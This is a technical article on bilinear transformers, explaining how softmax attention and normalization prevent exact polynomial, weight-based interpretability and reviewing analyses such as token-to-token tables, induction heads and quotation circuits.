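# Softmax attention and normalization in bilinear transformers

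## Background: transformers, bilinear layers and weight-based analysis

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. The stack alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which transform each token's vector separately.

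Each MLP layer in a standard transformer applies a fixed nonlinear function, called an activation function, to each number separately. In a bilinear transformer, each MLP layer instead computes two linear maps of the input and multiplies the results together, with no activation function. This change reduces performance only slightly, and it lets researchers write each MLP layer exactly as a table of coefficients and study it with linear algebra, without running the model on any text. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute. It is motivated partly by safety, because people would like to know what a model can do before an unexpected input triggers it.

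A transformer with bilinear MLPs is still not a polynomial as a whole, because attention and normalization both divide by numbers that depend on the input. Attention does this in softmax, which turns scores into proportions, and normalization does it when rescaling each token's vector before a layer uses it. A polynomial is a sum of products of input values with fixed coefficients, so it cannot include this kind of division.

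### One transformer block

The residual stream is a vector at each token position. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector, and every layer adds its output to it. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and layers affect one another only through what they add to it.

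A block consists of one attention layer and one MLP layer:

x ← x + Attention(Norm(x))

x ← x + MLP(Norm(x))

Normalization here acts on the copy of the stream that enters a layer and leaves the stream unchanged. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), who introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, instead normalized the stream after adding each layer's output to it, but most later language models normalize each layer's input. They usually normalize once more before the unembedding, so a model with twelve blocks has 25 normalizations, two per block and one at the end.

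An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel and add their outputs together. Write x_i for the (normalized) vector at position i. A head first computes a score for every pair of positions:

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / √d_k

Softmax then turns the scores for position i into positive weights that sum to 1:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_{k ≤ i} exp(s_ik)

The head's output at position i is a weighted sum over that position and the ones before it:

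output_i = Σ_{j ≤ i} A_ij W_OV x_j

The table A is the attention pattern. The sums stop at i because a language model must predict the next token without seeing it. A head is usually described as having four matrices, for queries, keys, values and output, but Elhage and colleagues point out that these only act in pairs, as W_QK = W_QᵀW_K and W_OV = W_O W_V. The QK matrix determines where a head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it copies from there. Vaswani and colleagues divide the scores by the square root of d_k, the dimension of the query and key vectors, because they suspected that large scores would push softmax into regions where gradients almost vanish.

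Normalization comes in two common forms. For a vector x with n entries,

LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + b, with μ = (1/n) Σ x_i and σ = √((1/n) Σ (x_i − μ)²)

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / √((1/n) Σ x_i²)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and g and b are learned. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed RMSNorm on the hunch that subtracting the mean was dispensable. Their models performed about as well without it and ran 7 to 64 percent faster. The denominator is the normalization scale, and dividing by it discards the vector's length. RMSNorm gives the same output for (3, 4) as for (30, 40), namely (0.85, 1.13) when g is all ones.

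### The bilinear layer

A standard MLP layer computes D σ(Lx). The matrix L maps a token's vector x to a longer vector of hidden values, the activation function σ acts on each of them, and the matrix D maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. A bilinear layer has a second matrix R in place of the activation function:

D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx))

Bilinear layers predate transformers. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, follows a 2016 paper on gated linear units in crediting the bilinear layer to a 2007 language model by Mnih and Hinton. Gated linear units, including the SwiGLU variant used in many current models, have the same product form but apply an activation function to one of the two factors.

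Shazeer trained a series of transformers to fill in missing stretches of text. The models differed only in their MLP layers, and he narrowed the layers with three matrices so that every model had the same number of parameters. On held-out text the bilinear model reached a loss of 1.648, against 1.677 for ReLU, 1.679 for GELU and 1.636 for SwiGLU (lower is better). In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) got similar results with small six-layer models trained on children's stories. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 for bilinear layers and 1.321 for SwiGLU. With equal training time, SwiGLU's advantage shrank to 0.001.

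Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, to bilinear layers. TinyLlama uses SwiGLU, whose activation function becomes linear at one setting. They moved it gradually to that setting during 120 million tokens of further training, then trained for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same text with its activation function intact, and the gap was still closing when they stopped.

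What the bilinear form buys is easiest to see with two inputs. Suppose that for one hidden value the row of L is (1, 2) and the row of R is (3, −1). The hidden value is

(x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ − x₂) = 3x₁² + 5x₁x₂ − 2x₂²

In matrix form this is xᵀQx, where Q is the outer product of the two rows. The rows of Q are (3, −1) and (6, −2), and the entry in row i and column j is the coefficient of the product x_i x_j. Pearce and colleagues call Q an interaction matrix. For x = (2, 1), the two factors are 4 and 5, so their product is 20. The polynomial gives the same value, 12 + 10 − 2 = 20.

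The entries −1 and 6 of Q both multiply x₁x₂, so the layer depends only on their sum, 5. The convention is to split the sum evenly, which gives the symmetric matrix with rows (3, 2.5) and (2.5, −2). More generally, any square matrix Q is the sum of a symmetric part, ½(Q + Qᵀ), and an antisymmetric part, S = ½(Q − Qᵀ). Since xᵀSx is a single number, it equals its own transpose, xᵀSᵀx, which is −xᵀSx. So xᵀSx is zero for every x, and S contributes nothing to the layer.

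Symmetry is also useful because a symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors, so the output splits into squared terms that do not interact. The eigenvalues in the example are about 4.04 and −3.04, so the hidden value is 4.04(v·x)² − 3.04(w·x)², where v and w are the matching unit eigenvectors.

A real layer has thousands of hidden values, and D mixes them. Give the example another hidden value, x₂(x₁ + x₂), and suppose that some output of the layer takes 1 times the original value and −2 times the new one. That output is

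3x₁² + 5x₁x₂ − 2x₂² − 2(x₁x₂ + x₂²) = 3x₁² + 3x₁x₂ − 4x₂²

Its symmetric matrix, with rows (3, 1.5) and (1.5, −4), is the same mixture of the two hidden values' matrices. So every output of the layer has one matrix, and so does every direction in the output space, since a direction is just another mixture. Stacked together, the matrices form a third-order tensor, a block of numbers with three indices:

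B_aij = Σ_h D_ah L_hi R_hj

output_a = Σ_ij B_aij x_i x_j

The index a runs over outputs, i and j over pairs of inputs, and h over hidden values. Averaging B_aij with B_aji makes each slice symmetric. B does not have to be written out in full. In the six-layer model of Pearce and colleagues, the residual stream has 512 dimensions and each MLP layer has 2,048 hidden values, so B would have about 134 million entries, while D, L and R together have about 3 million. These three matrices, joined along the shared index h, form a small tensor network, which stores a very large table of coefficients as smaller tables.

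Many layers also add constants, called biases, before the multiplication. These layers fit the same scheme if a 1 is appended to the input vector, because products with that extra entry supply linear and constant terms alongside the pairwise ones.

### Why ReLU and GELU do not allow this

ReLU returns max(0, z). GELU, which is smooth, returns z times the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. As z goes to minus infinity, ReLU stays at 0 and GELU approaches 0, whereas every non-constant polynomial goes to plus or minus infinity. So no finite table of polynomial coefficients reproduces either function on all inputs.

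The practical problem with activation functions such as ReLU is that an input has no separate contribution to the output. In ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂), raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 when x₂ is 0, but has no effect when x₂ is −1, because the sum is negative before and after. With hundreds of inputs, the effect of each one depends on all the others. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, write that activation functions create interactions "typically of all orders" between input features, meaning pairs, triples and every larger group.

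Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, writes each of these layers, without the final matrix D, as m(x) ⊙ Wx, where a "modifier" m(x) scales the entries of the linear map Wx. For ReLU, each entry of the modifier is one if the corresponding hidden value is positive and zero otherwise. In general, one can find the modifier only by running the layer and comparing its values before and after the activation function, which is circular if the aim is to understand the layer. In a bilinear layer, the modifier is Lx, a linear function of the input. All features still interact, but the output is a sum over pairs of features, so a researcher can study one pair at a time.

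### What weight-based analysis promises

Weight-based analysis means working out what a model computes from its parameters alone. When the parameters amount to polynomial coefficients, conclusions drawn from them apply to every input, including untested ones. For example, the eigenvalues of the first hidden value above guarantee that it lies between −3.04 and 4.04 for any x of length 1, which sampling inputs could not prove.

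The more common approach is to run a model on a large body of text, record its activations (the numbers it computes internally) and look for patterns in them. Much recent work uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to express each recorded vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions often correspond to recognisable concepts. But Pearce and colleagues object that such methods "only describe which features are present, not how they are formed", and the results depend on the text used.

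The toy example shows how that can go wrong. Suppose that either x₁ or x₂ was zero in every recorded input. The term 5x₁x₂ would then always be zero, so 3x₁² − 2x₂² would fit the recordings perfectly. A researcher who trusted the recordings would predict 1 for the input (1, 1), but the layer would return 6. The researcher could read the missing coefficient, 5, from the weights.

An exact description can still be far too long to read. Elhage and colleagues expanded the OV matrix of a single attention head to map tokens to tokens, and with a vocabulary of about 50,000, the result had about 2.5 billion entries. Weight-based analysis is also not entirely independent of data. Extracting a matrix from the tensor requires choosing an output direction, and in deep language models Pearce and colleagues take these directions from sparse autoencoders, which they train on recorded activations. The weights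 are enough to describe exactly how the layer computes its output along a chosen direction, but not to establish whether that direction means anything to a human.

### From attention-only models to bilinear ones

Elhage and colleagues published their framework in December 2021. They studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, and multiplied out the weights to express the logits as a sum over paths from input tokens to output tokens. They left MLPs out partly because attention heads posed new problems that were easier to treat in isolation, and partly because they had had much less success understanding MLP layers. In an appendix, they add that the GELU activation prevented them from treating an MLP layer as linear, as they had treated attention. They called the omission of MLPs a major weakness. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They also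 set layer normalization aside in the main text, but explained in an appendix how to absorb everything except the division into neighbouring weights.

Sharkey's 2023 note extends the equations of Elhage and colleagues to MLPs in theory, without experiments. Sharkey writes the bilinear layer as a third-order tensor, inserts it into those equations, and expands a complete one-layer transformer. Because a bilinear layer multiplies two copies of its input, each MLP term has two slots. A token's embedding can enter each slot directly or through an attention head. With 12 heads, there are 13 options per slot and therefore 13 × 13 = 169 terms, each a product of weight matrices and attention patterns. Sharkey leaves the lengthy expansions for deeper models to the reader.

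Softmax appears in these equations only where Sharkey defines the attention pattern. After that, Sharkey treats the pattern as already computed and never expands its symbol, although its entries depend on the input tokens. Sharkey does not mention layer normalization, and the model in the equations goes from embedding to attention to MLP with no rescaling. The claim to give "linearized expressions for transformers with both attention and MLP layers" therefore holds for a model without normalization and for attention patterns that are already known.

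Pearce, Sharkey and colleagues then trained bilinear models and analyzed their weights in a paper published at ICLR 2025. They began with small image classifiers, then trained language models with 33 million, 162 million and 335 million parameters. The language models followed standard designs, except that bilinear layers replaced the ordinary MLPs. Softmax and normalization therefore remained between the bilinear layers, which can be described exactly. This line of research is still small. *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, a survey from August 2026, counts three substantive works on interpretability, including the work on bilinear MLPs.

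## How softmax and normalization stop a bilinear transformer from being a polynomial

Between one bilinear layer and the next, a standard transformer normalizes the residual stream, applies softmax attention and normalizes again. If each of these steps were a polynomial, the whole model would be one too, because composing polynomials gives a polynomial. But softmax and normalization are not polynomials. A non-constant polynomial is unbounded, whereas an attention weight always lies between 0 and 1, and the output of RMSNorm always has length √n when the gain g is all ones.

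Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* that non-polynomial operations between components prevent researchers from computing a model's properties algebraically from its weights, especially for mechanisms that span several layers. Researchers can still describe each bilinear layer exactly, but they cannot multiply the descriptions together. Normalization is less of an obstacle than softmax, because most of it can be folded into neighbouring weights, and in some models the rest is nearly polynomial.

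### Softmax

The attention scores themselves cause no difficulty. Each score s_ij multiplies entries of x_i by entries of x_j, so it has degree 2, and its coefficients are the entries of W_QK. The trouble starts when softmax exponentiates the scores. The power series of the exponential,

exp(s) = 1 + s + s²/2 + s³/6 + …

never ends, so it contains products of input values of unlimited degree.

Softmax then divides by the sum of the exponentials, which makes each weight depend on every token in view. If a position attends to two tokens with scores 0 and 1, the exponentials are 1 and 2.72, and the weights are 0.27 and 0.73. Adding a third token with score 2, whose exponential is 7.39, lowers the first two weights to 0.09 and 0.24, although their scores haven't changed. The ratio between them is still 2.72. So for any pair of tokens, the QK matrix fixes the ratio of their weights, but the size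 of each weight also depends on the other tokens in view.

Cutting the series off after a few terms, for example after s²/2, turns every exponential into a polynomial and each attention weight into a ratio of two polynomials. This approximates softmax well for scores 0 and 1, giving weights of 0.29 and 0.71 where softmax gives 0.27 and 0.73. But softmax gives the same weights when all scores rise by the same amount, and the truncated version does not. For scores 10 and 11, the truncated weights are 0.46 and 0.54, while the softmax weights are unchanged.

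The truncated version is less accurate when scores differ widely. Suppose one token has a score of 10 and a thousand others have a score of 0. Softmax gives the first token 96 percent of the attention, but the truncated version gives it only 6 percent. The truncated version can also give a token with a negative score more attention than a token with a higher score, since a score of −3 yields 1 − 3 + 4.5 = 2.5 and a score of 0 yields 1.

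Adding terms to the Taylor series improves the approximation, but slowly. Approximating exp(10) to within 1 percent takes terms up to s¹⁸, which have degree 36 in the token vectors. The same series evaluated at −10 gives about 54, while the true value is 0.00005. Normalization helps because it fixes the length of the vectors, so a trained head's weights limit how large its scores can be. A long enough series is accurate for every score within that limit, but the required degree grows roughly in proportion to the limit. Softmax also still divides by its denominator, so the result is not a polynomial.

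One can also change the arithmetic. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (Riggs, 2026) reports on language models built from bilinear layers and a polynomial form of attention. A commenter on the report suggested that softmax fits into a tensor network under a different semiring, a number system with its own versions of addition and multiplication. In the log semiring, for instance, "adding" a and b means taking log(exp(a) + exp(b)), so the logarithm of softmax's denominator is the "sum" of the scores. Riggs agreed that this works for joining tensors together, but replied that recent work on these models relies on ordinary arithmetic to use linear algebra tools such as cosine similarity. Switching would allow more nonlinear functions but would probably make the models harder to interpret.

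### The parts of normalization that fold away

Of the operations in LayerNorm, only the division by the scale resists folding.

Subtracting the mean is linear, so it can be folded into the layers that write to the stream. Folding it into the layer that reads the stream is not enough, because LayerNorm also uses the mean to compute the scale. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (Guo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) folds it into the writing layers by subtracting the mean of each weight matrix column from every entry in that column. For example, the column (5, 1, 0) becomes (3, −1, −2). Each column then sums to zero, and so does the layer's output, because it is a weighted sum of the columns.

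Apart from biases, everything added to the residual stream is the output of a matrix: the embedding matrix, W_OV for an attention head, or D for a bilinear layer. Centring the columns of these matrices and any biases added to the stream gives the stream mean zero at every position, so LayerNorm reduces to RMSNorm with a gain and a bias. The model's predictions do not change, because every layer that reads the stream would have subtracted the mean anyway. This works for bilinear layers too, because D is applied after the multiplication.

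Guo and colleagues extend this to arbitrary networks with an algorithm that traces back from each LayerNorm through additions and rescalings. The mean subtraction can be folded exactly into earlier linear layers if every path ends at a linear layer or at a layer whose output already has mean zero, but generally not if a path reaches a ReLU or softmax first. They find that most LayerNorms in widely used architectures meet this condition, and that replacing them with RMSNorm speeds up whole models by 2 to 12 percent.

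The gain folds in the other direction, into the layer that reads the stream. If g is (2, 0.5), a row (1, 2) of L becomes (2, 1), and the layer gives the same result without the gain. The same works for R, the query, key and value matrices, and the unembedding. L maps the bias b to the constant vector Lb, which becomes a bias of the bilinear layer.

Engineers use these identities to make models run faster. *Flash normalization* (2024) merges the gain into the next matrix, and *TPLA* (2025) does the same to split attention across several processors. *TPLA* also proves that once the gain is gone, rotating a vector, applying RMSNorm and rotating back gives the same result as applying RMSNorm directly. The remaining normalization scales a vector according to its length and has no preferred axes, so a researcher can describe the stream in whatever perpendicular directions are easiest to read.

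### The division that remains

After folding, normalization only divides x by its scale s. If s were the same for every input, this division would keep a polynomial a polynomial. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) uses such a fixed scale in image classifiers made of stacked bilinear layers. It divides by an average size taken over a batch of images, then folds that average into a neighbouring matrix after training. RMSNorm instead computes a new scale for every token, so s depends on x. *LENS* (2026), which proposes learned replacements for both softmax and LayerNorm, makes this dependence explicit by writing RMSNorm as a(x) ⊙ x, where the factors a(x) are functions of x.

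Normalization couples every component of the vector to every other. For example, RMSNorm turns (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13), but it turns (3, 12) into (0.34, 1.37). The first entry of the output falls by more than half even though the first entry of the input is still 3. A bilinear layer multiplies two such entries, which amplifies the change, so a hidden value that squares the first entry drops from 0.72 to 0.12.

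The coupling extends through the depth of the model. Suppose the MLP in block 1 writes a large component that only block 9 uses. That component stays in the stream and increases the scale that each normalization in between divides by, so the layers in blocks 2 to 8 receive smaller values of everything else, even if their matrices map the component's direction to zero. Within one layer, the coefficients still give the relative strength of different pairs of inputs, but not the size of a pair's effect on the stream, which also depends on everything else in the vector.

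### Clearing the denominators in a stack of bilinear MLPs

We can still undo some of this division with elementary algebra. Consider a stack of bilinear MLPs with residual connections, no attention and no biases, where each layer is preceded by an RMSNorm whose gain has been folded into the layer's weights. Let B(x) = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)) be the layer's output.

Every term of B multiplies two entries of its input, so dividing the input by s divides the output by s²:

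B(x/s) = B(x)/s²

*Flash normalization* uses this identity to save multiplications, replacing two divisions by s with one division by s². For the present purpose, its value is that it removes the square root. The scale s is the square root of a mean, but s² is the mean itself, (x₁² + … + x_n²)/n, which is a polynomial. A complete block is then

x + B(x/s) = x + B(x)/s² = (s²x + B(x))/s²

with polynomials above and below the line.

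As a numerical check, let x = (3, 4) and B(x) = (x₁x₂, 0). Then s² = 12.5 and B(x) = (12, 0). The left side is (3 + 12/12.5, 4) = (3.96, 4). The right side has numerator (37.5 + 12, 50) = (49.5, 50), which divided by 12.5 also gives (3.96, 4). For general inputs, the entries of the numerator are ½x₁³ + ½x₁x₂² + x₁x₂ and ½x₁²x₂ + ½x₂³.

The next RMSNorm cancels the divisor, because it discards a vector's length. It turns both (3.96, 4) and (49.5, 50) into (0.995, 1.005), so the next layer reads the same thing whether or not anyone divides by 12.5. The stream itself still carries the divisor, however, and the next layer's output joins that stream. So the algebra has to keep track of it. Write the stream after some number of blocks as P/q, where P is a vector of polynomials and q is a single polynomial, and let ρ² be the mean square of P. The next layer reads P/ρ, and the stream becomes

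P/q + B(P)/ρ² = (ρ²P + qB(P))/(qρ²)

The new numerator is ρ²P + qB(P), and the new divisor is qρ². In the example, the second block uses the same B, with P = (49.5, 50), q = 12.5 and ρ² = 2475.125. The formula gives (4.96, 4), which matches the result of running the block directly. Dropping q after the first block would give (50.5, 50), which points in a different direction because its entries are almost equal.

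Each term in these two formulas multiplies three entries of the combined vector (q, P), so each block at most triples the degree. The combined vector starts as (1, x), which has degree 1, so after L blocks the degree is at most 3^L. Dooms and colleagues give a bound of 2^L for bilinear layers without normalization. With six layers, the bounds are 729 and 64. Each block applies one fixed table of coefficients to three copies of the same vector, so the stack is a tensor network, which represents the enormous polynomial without writing it out.

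The normalization before the unembedding cancels q but leaves one division, P/ρ, where ρ is a square root. Because ρ is a single positive number that divides the scores of all possible next tokens, it affects how confident the prediction is but not the order of the tokens. Which token ranks first therefore depends only on polynomials.

Clearing denominators only moves the coupling between components into the coefficients. In a 512-dimensional stream, the first entry of s²x alone expands into 512 cubic terms, one for each component that contributes to the scale. The description is exact for every input, but much longer than that of a bilinear layer without normalization.

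### Where the algebra stops

Real implementations add a small stabilising constant ε to the mean square before taking the root, which prevents division by zero. With this constant, RMSNorm no longer ignores a vector's length completely, so the divisor q does not cancel exactly. *Flash normalization* points out that ε has an appreciable effect only on vectors that are already very small. The algebra can also absorb it, since normalizing P/q now gives

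P/√(ρ² + εq²)

and the quantity under the root is still a polynomial. Replacing ρ² by ρ² + εq² throughout keeps three factors in every term and preserves the 3^L bound. In the example, with ε = 0.00001, the extra term is 0.0016 against a ρ² of 2475. What ε does spoil is the shortcut at the end, where q now stays under the final root.

Biases inside the bilinear layer do more damage. With biases l and r, one hidden value is

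(Lx/s + l)(Rx/s + r) = (Lx + sl)(Rx + sr)/s²

where L and R stand for single rows. Multiplying out the numerator produces the terms s·l·Rx and s·r·Lx, which contain s to the first power and bring back the square root. LayerNorm's own bias has the same effect, because folding it creates constants of just this kind. The derivation therefore needs layers without input biases, which *Flash normalization* notes is the convention in Llama, Mistral and many other language models. Alternatively, a designer could divide the constants by s along with everything else.

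The derivation does not extend through softmax attention. When a head reads normalized vectors, its scores contain the factor 1/(s_i s_j). Softmax puts that factor inside an exponential, so multiplying through by a common denominator cannot remove it. In a standard transformer, an attention layer separates each MLP from the next, so the derivation covers only one bilinear layer at a time.

Replacing softmax does not fully solve the problem. Bilinear attention, whose pattern is the product of two score tables, is a polynomial when its inputs are not normalized. For position i it computes

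output_i = Σ_j (x_iᵀW₁x_j)(x_iᵀW₂x_j) W_OV x_j

Each term contains x_i twice, once as a query in each table, and x_j three times, once as a key in each table and once as a value. The total of five matches the degree that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues give for the layer. Normalizing the inputs therefore divides each term by s_i²s_j³. The factor s_i² is a polynomial, but s_j³ is s_j² times s_j, which leaves the square root s_j for every source token.

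The leftover roots also differ from token to token. If two tokens have mean squares of 2 and 3, their contributions contain 1/√2 and 1/√3. Multiplying the sum by √2 clears the first root but turns the second into √(2/3), and no later normalization can cancel both. Without normalization in the value path, the roots would disappear, since each source token's scale would enter only twice. But the common denominator would still have to include the mean square of every source token, and the degree would grow with both the length of the text and the number of layers.

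To keep their two-layer attention model bilinear, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues replace separate scales with a single one, computed from the first token's vector. They divide the whole sequence by this scale once, just before the unembedding.

### Riggs's claim that RMSNorm is a tensor network

The derivation bears on a claim that Riggs has made without giving an argument. In the discussion of the 2026 post, Riggs wrote that the models use RMSNorm, "which can be treated as a tensor network as well", and said that an explanation was forthcoming from Thomas Dooms. Elsewhere in 2026, Riggs called RMSNorm "secretly a tensor network". The 2025 paper by Dooms and colleagues does not settle the claim, because it uses a batch average, which avoids input-dependent scales. The *MLPs* chapter of their group's online tutorial has the headings "Normalisation" and "Normalisation & residuals", but no text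 under either.

For a stack of bilinear MLPs without input biases, the algebra above supports the claim, apart from the last division. But Riggs's models also contain bilinear attention, where the leftover square roots prevent the same argument from working. A looser reading of the claim would cover attention too. If each token's 1/s counts as an additional input, RMSNorm is a multiplication, and any model without softmax is a polynomial in the token vectors and the 1/s values. But the 1/s values depend on the token vectors, so the polynomial's coefficients would no longer capture the full effect of changing a token.

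Riggs names one exception, which is that the models also normalize the queries and keys inside each attention head. Riggs concedes that this "isn't a tensor network" and adds that compositionality is on a spectrum. The problem arises because the two score tables have different query matrices, Q₁ and Q₂. Normalizing a query Q₁x_i cancels the scale s_i but divides by the root mean square of Q₁x_i instead, and scores in the other table are divided by the root mean square of Q₂x_i. The product of these two root mean squares is the square root of a degree-4 polynomial, which in general is not itself a polynomial. If both tables shared one query matrix, the two roots would be equal and their product would be a mean square, which is a polynomial. The same is true of the keys.

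## What the weights show while softmax and normalization stay in place

Researchers can't write a whole transformer as a polynomial when it contains softmax and normalization, but they can still read the matrices between those operations. The first detailed readings came from models with attention layers but no MLPs.

### Token-to-token tables

The simplest model with attention that Elhage and colleagues studied has a single attention layer. Write W_E for the embedding matrix and W_U for the unembedding. The logits are then a direct term, W_U W_E, plus one term for each head. The direct term depends only on the current token, so all it can capture is which tokens tend to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Each head's term comes from two tables, both with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

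QK table: W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E

OV table: W_U W_OV W_E

Each entry of the QK table is the attention score between a destination token, where the model is making its prediction, and an earlier source token. Each entry of the OV table is how much full attention to a source token would raise the logit of a possible next token. Together, the two tables describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. In one example, the source "Israel" and the destination "K" raise the probability of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset".

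Normalization hardly interferes with these tables. The first attention layer takes only token embeddings as input, so one can normalize every embedding in advance and build the tables from the results. The normalization before the unembedding only rescales all the logits at a position by the same number.

Large entries in the tables showed that most heads use much of their capacity for copying. A source token raises its own probability, and the head attends to it from places where it could plausibly come next. Elhage and colleagues measured copying with the eigenvalues of the OV table, which avoided reading billions of entries. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. The calculation takes little compute because the table passes through the head's 64 internal dimensions, so its nonzero eigenvalues are those of a 64 × 64 matrix.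 By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads.

The measure can mislead, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, an OV table with rows (4, −3) and (2, −1) has eigenvalues 1 and 2. Both are positive, yet the second token lowers its own logit because its diagonal entry is −1.

The tables also explained some odd predictions. A head's effect is the product of two factors, one that depends on the source and destination tokens and another that depends on the source and next tokens. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the expanded weights.

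### Induction heads

With two attention layers, a head in the second layer can use what a head in the first layer wrote to the stream. Elhage and colleagues looked for such pairs in the weights by multiplying the matrices of the two heads and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of its factors. This led them to induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before.

Suppose the text contains A B and later A again. At B's position, a first-layer head attends to the previous token and writes information about A into the stream. At the second A, the induction head looks for positions that carry this information, finds B, and copies B into the prediction. The relevant part of its score is an entry of another token-to-token table,

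W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV^prev W_E

where W_OV^prev belongs to the first-layer head. Rows stand for the destination token and columns for the token just before the source. For an induction head, this table should favour matching tokens, and its OV table should copy. The eigenvalues of both tables were strongly positive for all the induction heads in the model. The heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics are useless.

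Elhage and colleagues later corrected part of this analysis. A bug in their code had hidden some connections between heads, and two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The connection with the previous-token head remained after the correction.

### Scores are not attention weights

The QK table contains attention scores before softmax, so we can infer little from the size of an entry alone. If a destination token has scores of 5, 5 and 5 for the three tokens it can attend to, each receives a third of the attention. If another destination token has scores of 0, 0 and 2, the last token receives 79 percent, even though its score is lower than 5. Elhage and colleagues note that QK entries for different destination tokens are not comparable and that there is no clearly right way to normalize them.

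The weights also don't show which scores real text produces. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) compares the QK matrices of every head in five language models with the scores they produce on text. In the three models with 128-dimensional heads, the QK matrices had an effective rank of 66 to 75, meaning they spread their strength over about that many directions. The scores on text had an effective rank of only 10 or 11. Someone who reads such a QK matrix without data will therefore study many directions that text hardly uses.

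Softmax still allows guarantees, because raising one token's score while the others stay fixed always raises that token's share of the attention. If one of four tokens scores at least 5 more than each of the others, it receives at least 1/(1 + 3e⁻⁵), or 98 percent, of the attention. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) keeps softmax in the formula throughout and uses the QK and OV tables to prove how well small models perform. These models have one layer, one head and no MLP, and their task is to output the largest of K numbers.

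### Softmax heads can imitate MLP neurons

An attention-only model can be far from linear even though it has no activation functions. In *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, Huben and Morris (2023) prove that a softmax head can implement an MLP neuron. Their construction covers neurons with the SiLU activation function, z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which many SwiGLU layers use.

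Add an extra position with a fixed vector, called a bias token, and let each token attend only to itself and to the bias token. Suppose the neuron's input is z = v·x. Choose the QK matrix so that the token's score for itself is 0 and its score for the bias token is −z. Softmax then gives the token itself a weight of

1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the OV matrix copies z times the neuron's output vector from the token and nothing from the bias token, the head outputs z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) times that vector, which is exactly the neuron's output. The factor is 1.76 at z = 2 and −0.24 at z = −2. Rescaled versions of SiLU approximate GELU to within about 0.02 and ReLU as closely as desired.

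Huben and Morris hoped that this would let researchers apply attention techniques to MLPs. The number of heads is a serious obstacle, because each neuron needs its own. A layer of GPT-3, which has 96 heads, would need 49,152 more. The construction also needs an unusual attention mask. A model with the standard mask can imitate it only by adding very large numbers to the attention scores, over a billion in their example based on GPT-2.

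Even with few heads, the token-to-token tables would not make the neuron linear, because its activation function would now be in the attention pattern, which the tables leave out. The theorem concerns what heads can represent and isn't evidence that trained heads do this. But it does mean that softmax can rebuild activation functions even in a transformer whose MLPs have all been replaced with bilinear layers.

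### One attention layer followed by a bilinear MLP

The tables of Elhage and colleagues extend to models with an MLP if the MLP is bilinear. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention layer and one bilinear MLP on children's stories. They left out normalization, which did not affect this small model's loss.

At each position, the MLP reads the current token's embedding plus whatever the heads have brought from earlier tokens. Let e_a and e_b be the embeddings of an earlier token a and the current token b, and let Q_c be the symmetric interaction matrix for the logit of a possible next token c. When a head gives a an attention weight A, the MLP adds

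2A (W_OV e_a)ᵀ Q_c e_b

to that logit. Everything except A comes from the weights.

Pearce and colleagues computed these coefficients for the quotation mark as the next token. For one head, 99 of the 100 largest belonged to a verb of speaking, such as "say" or "shout", followed by a comma or a colon. This head helps to open quotations. Another head responds mainly to an earlier quotation mark followed by punctuation and helps to close quotations.

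The MLP has a separate coefficient for each combination of a, b and c, which an attention head alone does not. Within the limits of its size, the MLP can therefore raise "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" without also raising "keep … in bay".

The MLP also multiplies the current token's embedding by itself. The resulting terms don't involve attention weights, so they give an exact correction to the direct term's predictions of which token follows which. They mattered most for word pieces with many possible continuations, such as "pre", which can begin "precisely" or "prepare".

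This model is easy to interpret because both the inputs and outputs of its MLP can be described in terms of tokens. The inputs come from token embeddings through known matrices, and the outputs go straight to the logits. In a deeper model, most MLPs read a mixture of earlier layers' outputs and write to later layers, so there is no ready-made list of meaningful directions.

### The sentiment-negation circuit

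For their later paper on bilinear MLPs, Pearce and colleagues analyzed three deeper language models. The smallest has six layers and, apart from its MLPs, follows the design of Llama 2, which uses softmax attention and RMSNorm. The other two have 12 and 16 layers. In the appendix, they describe these two as following GPT-2 small and medium, which use softmax attention and LayerNorm.

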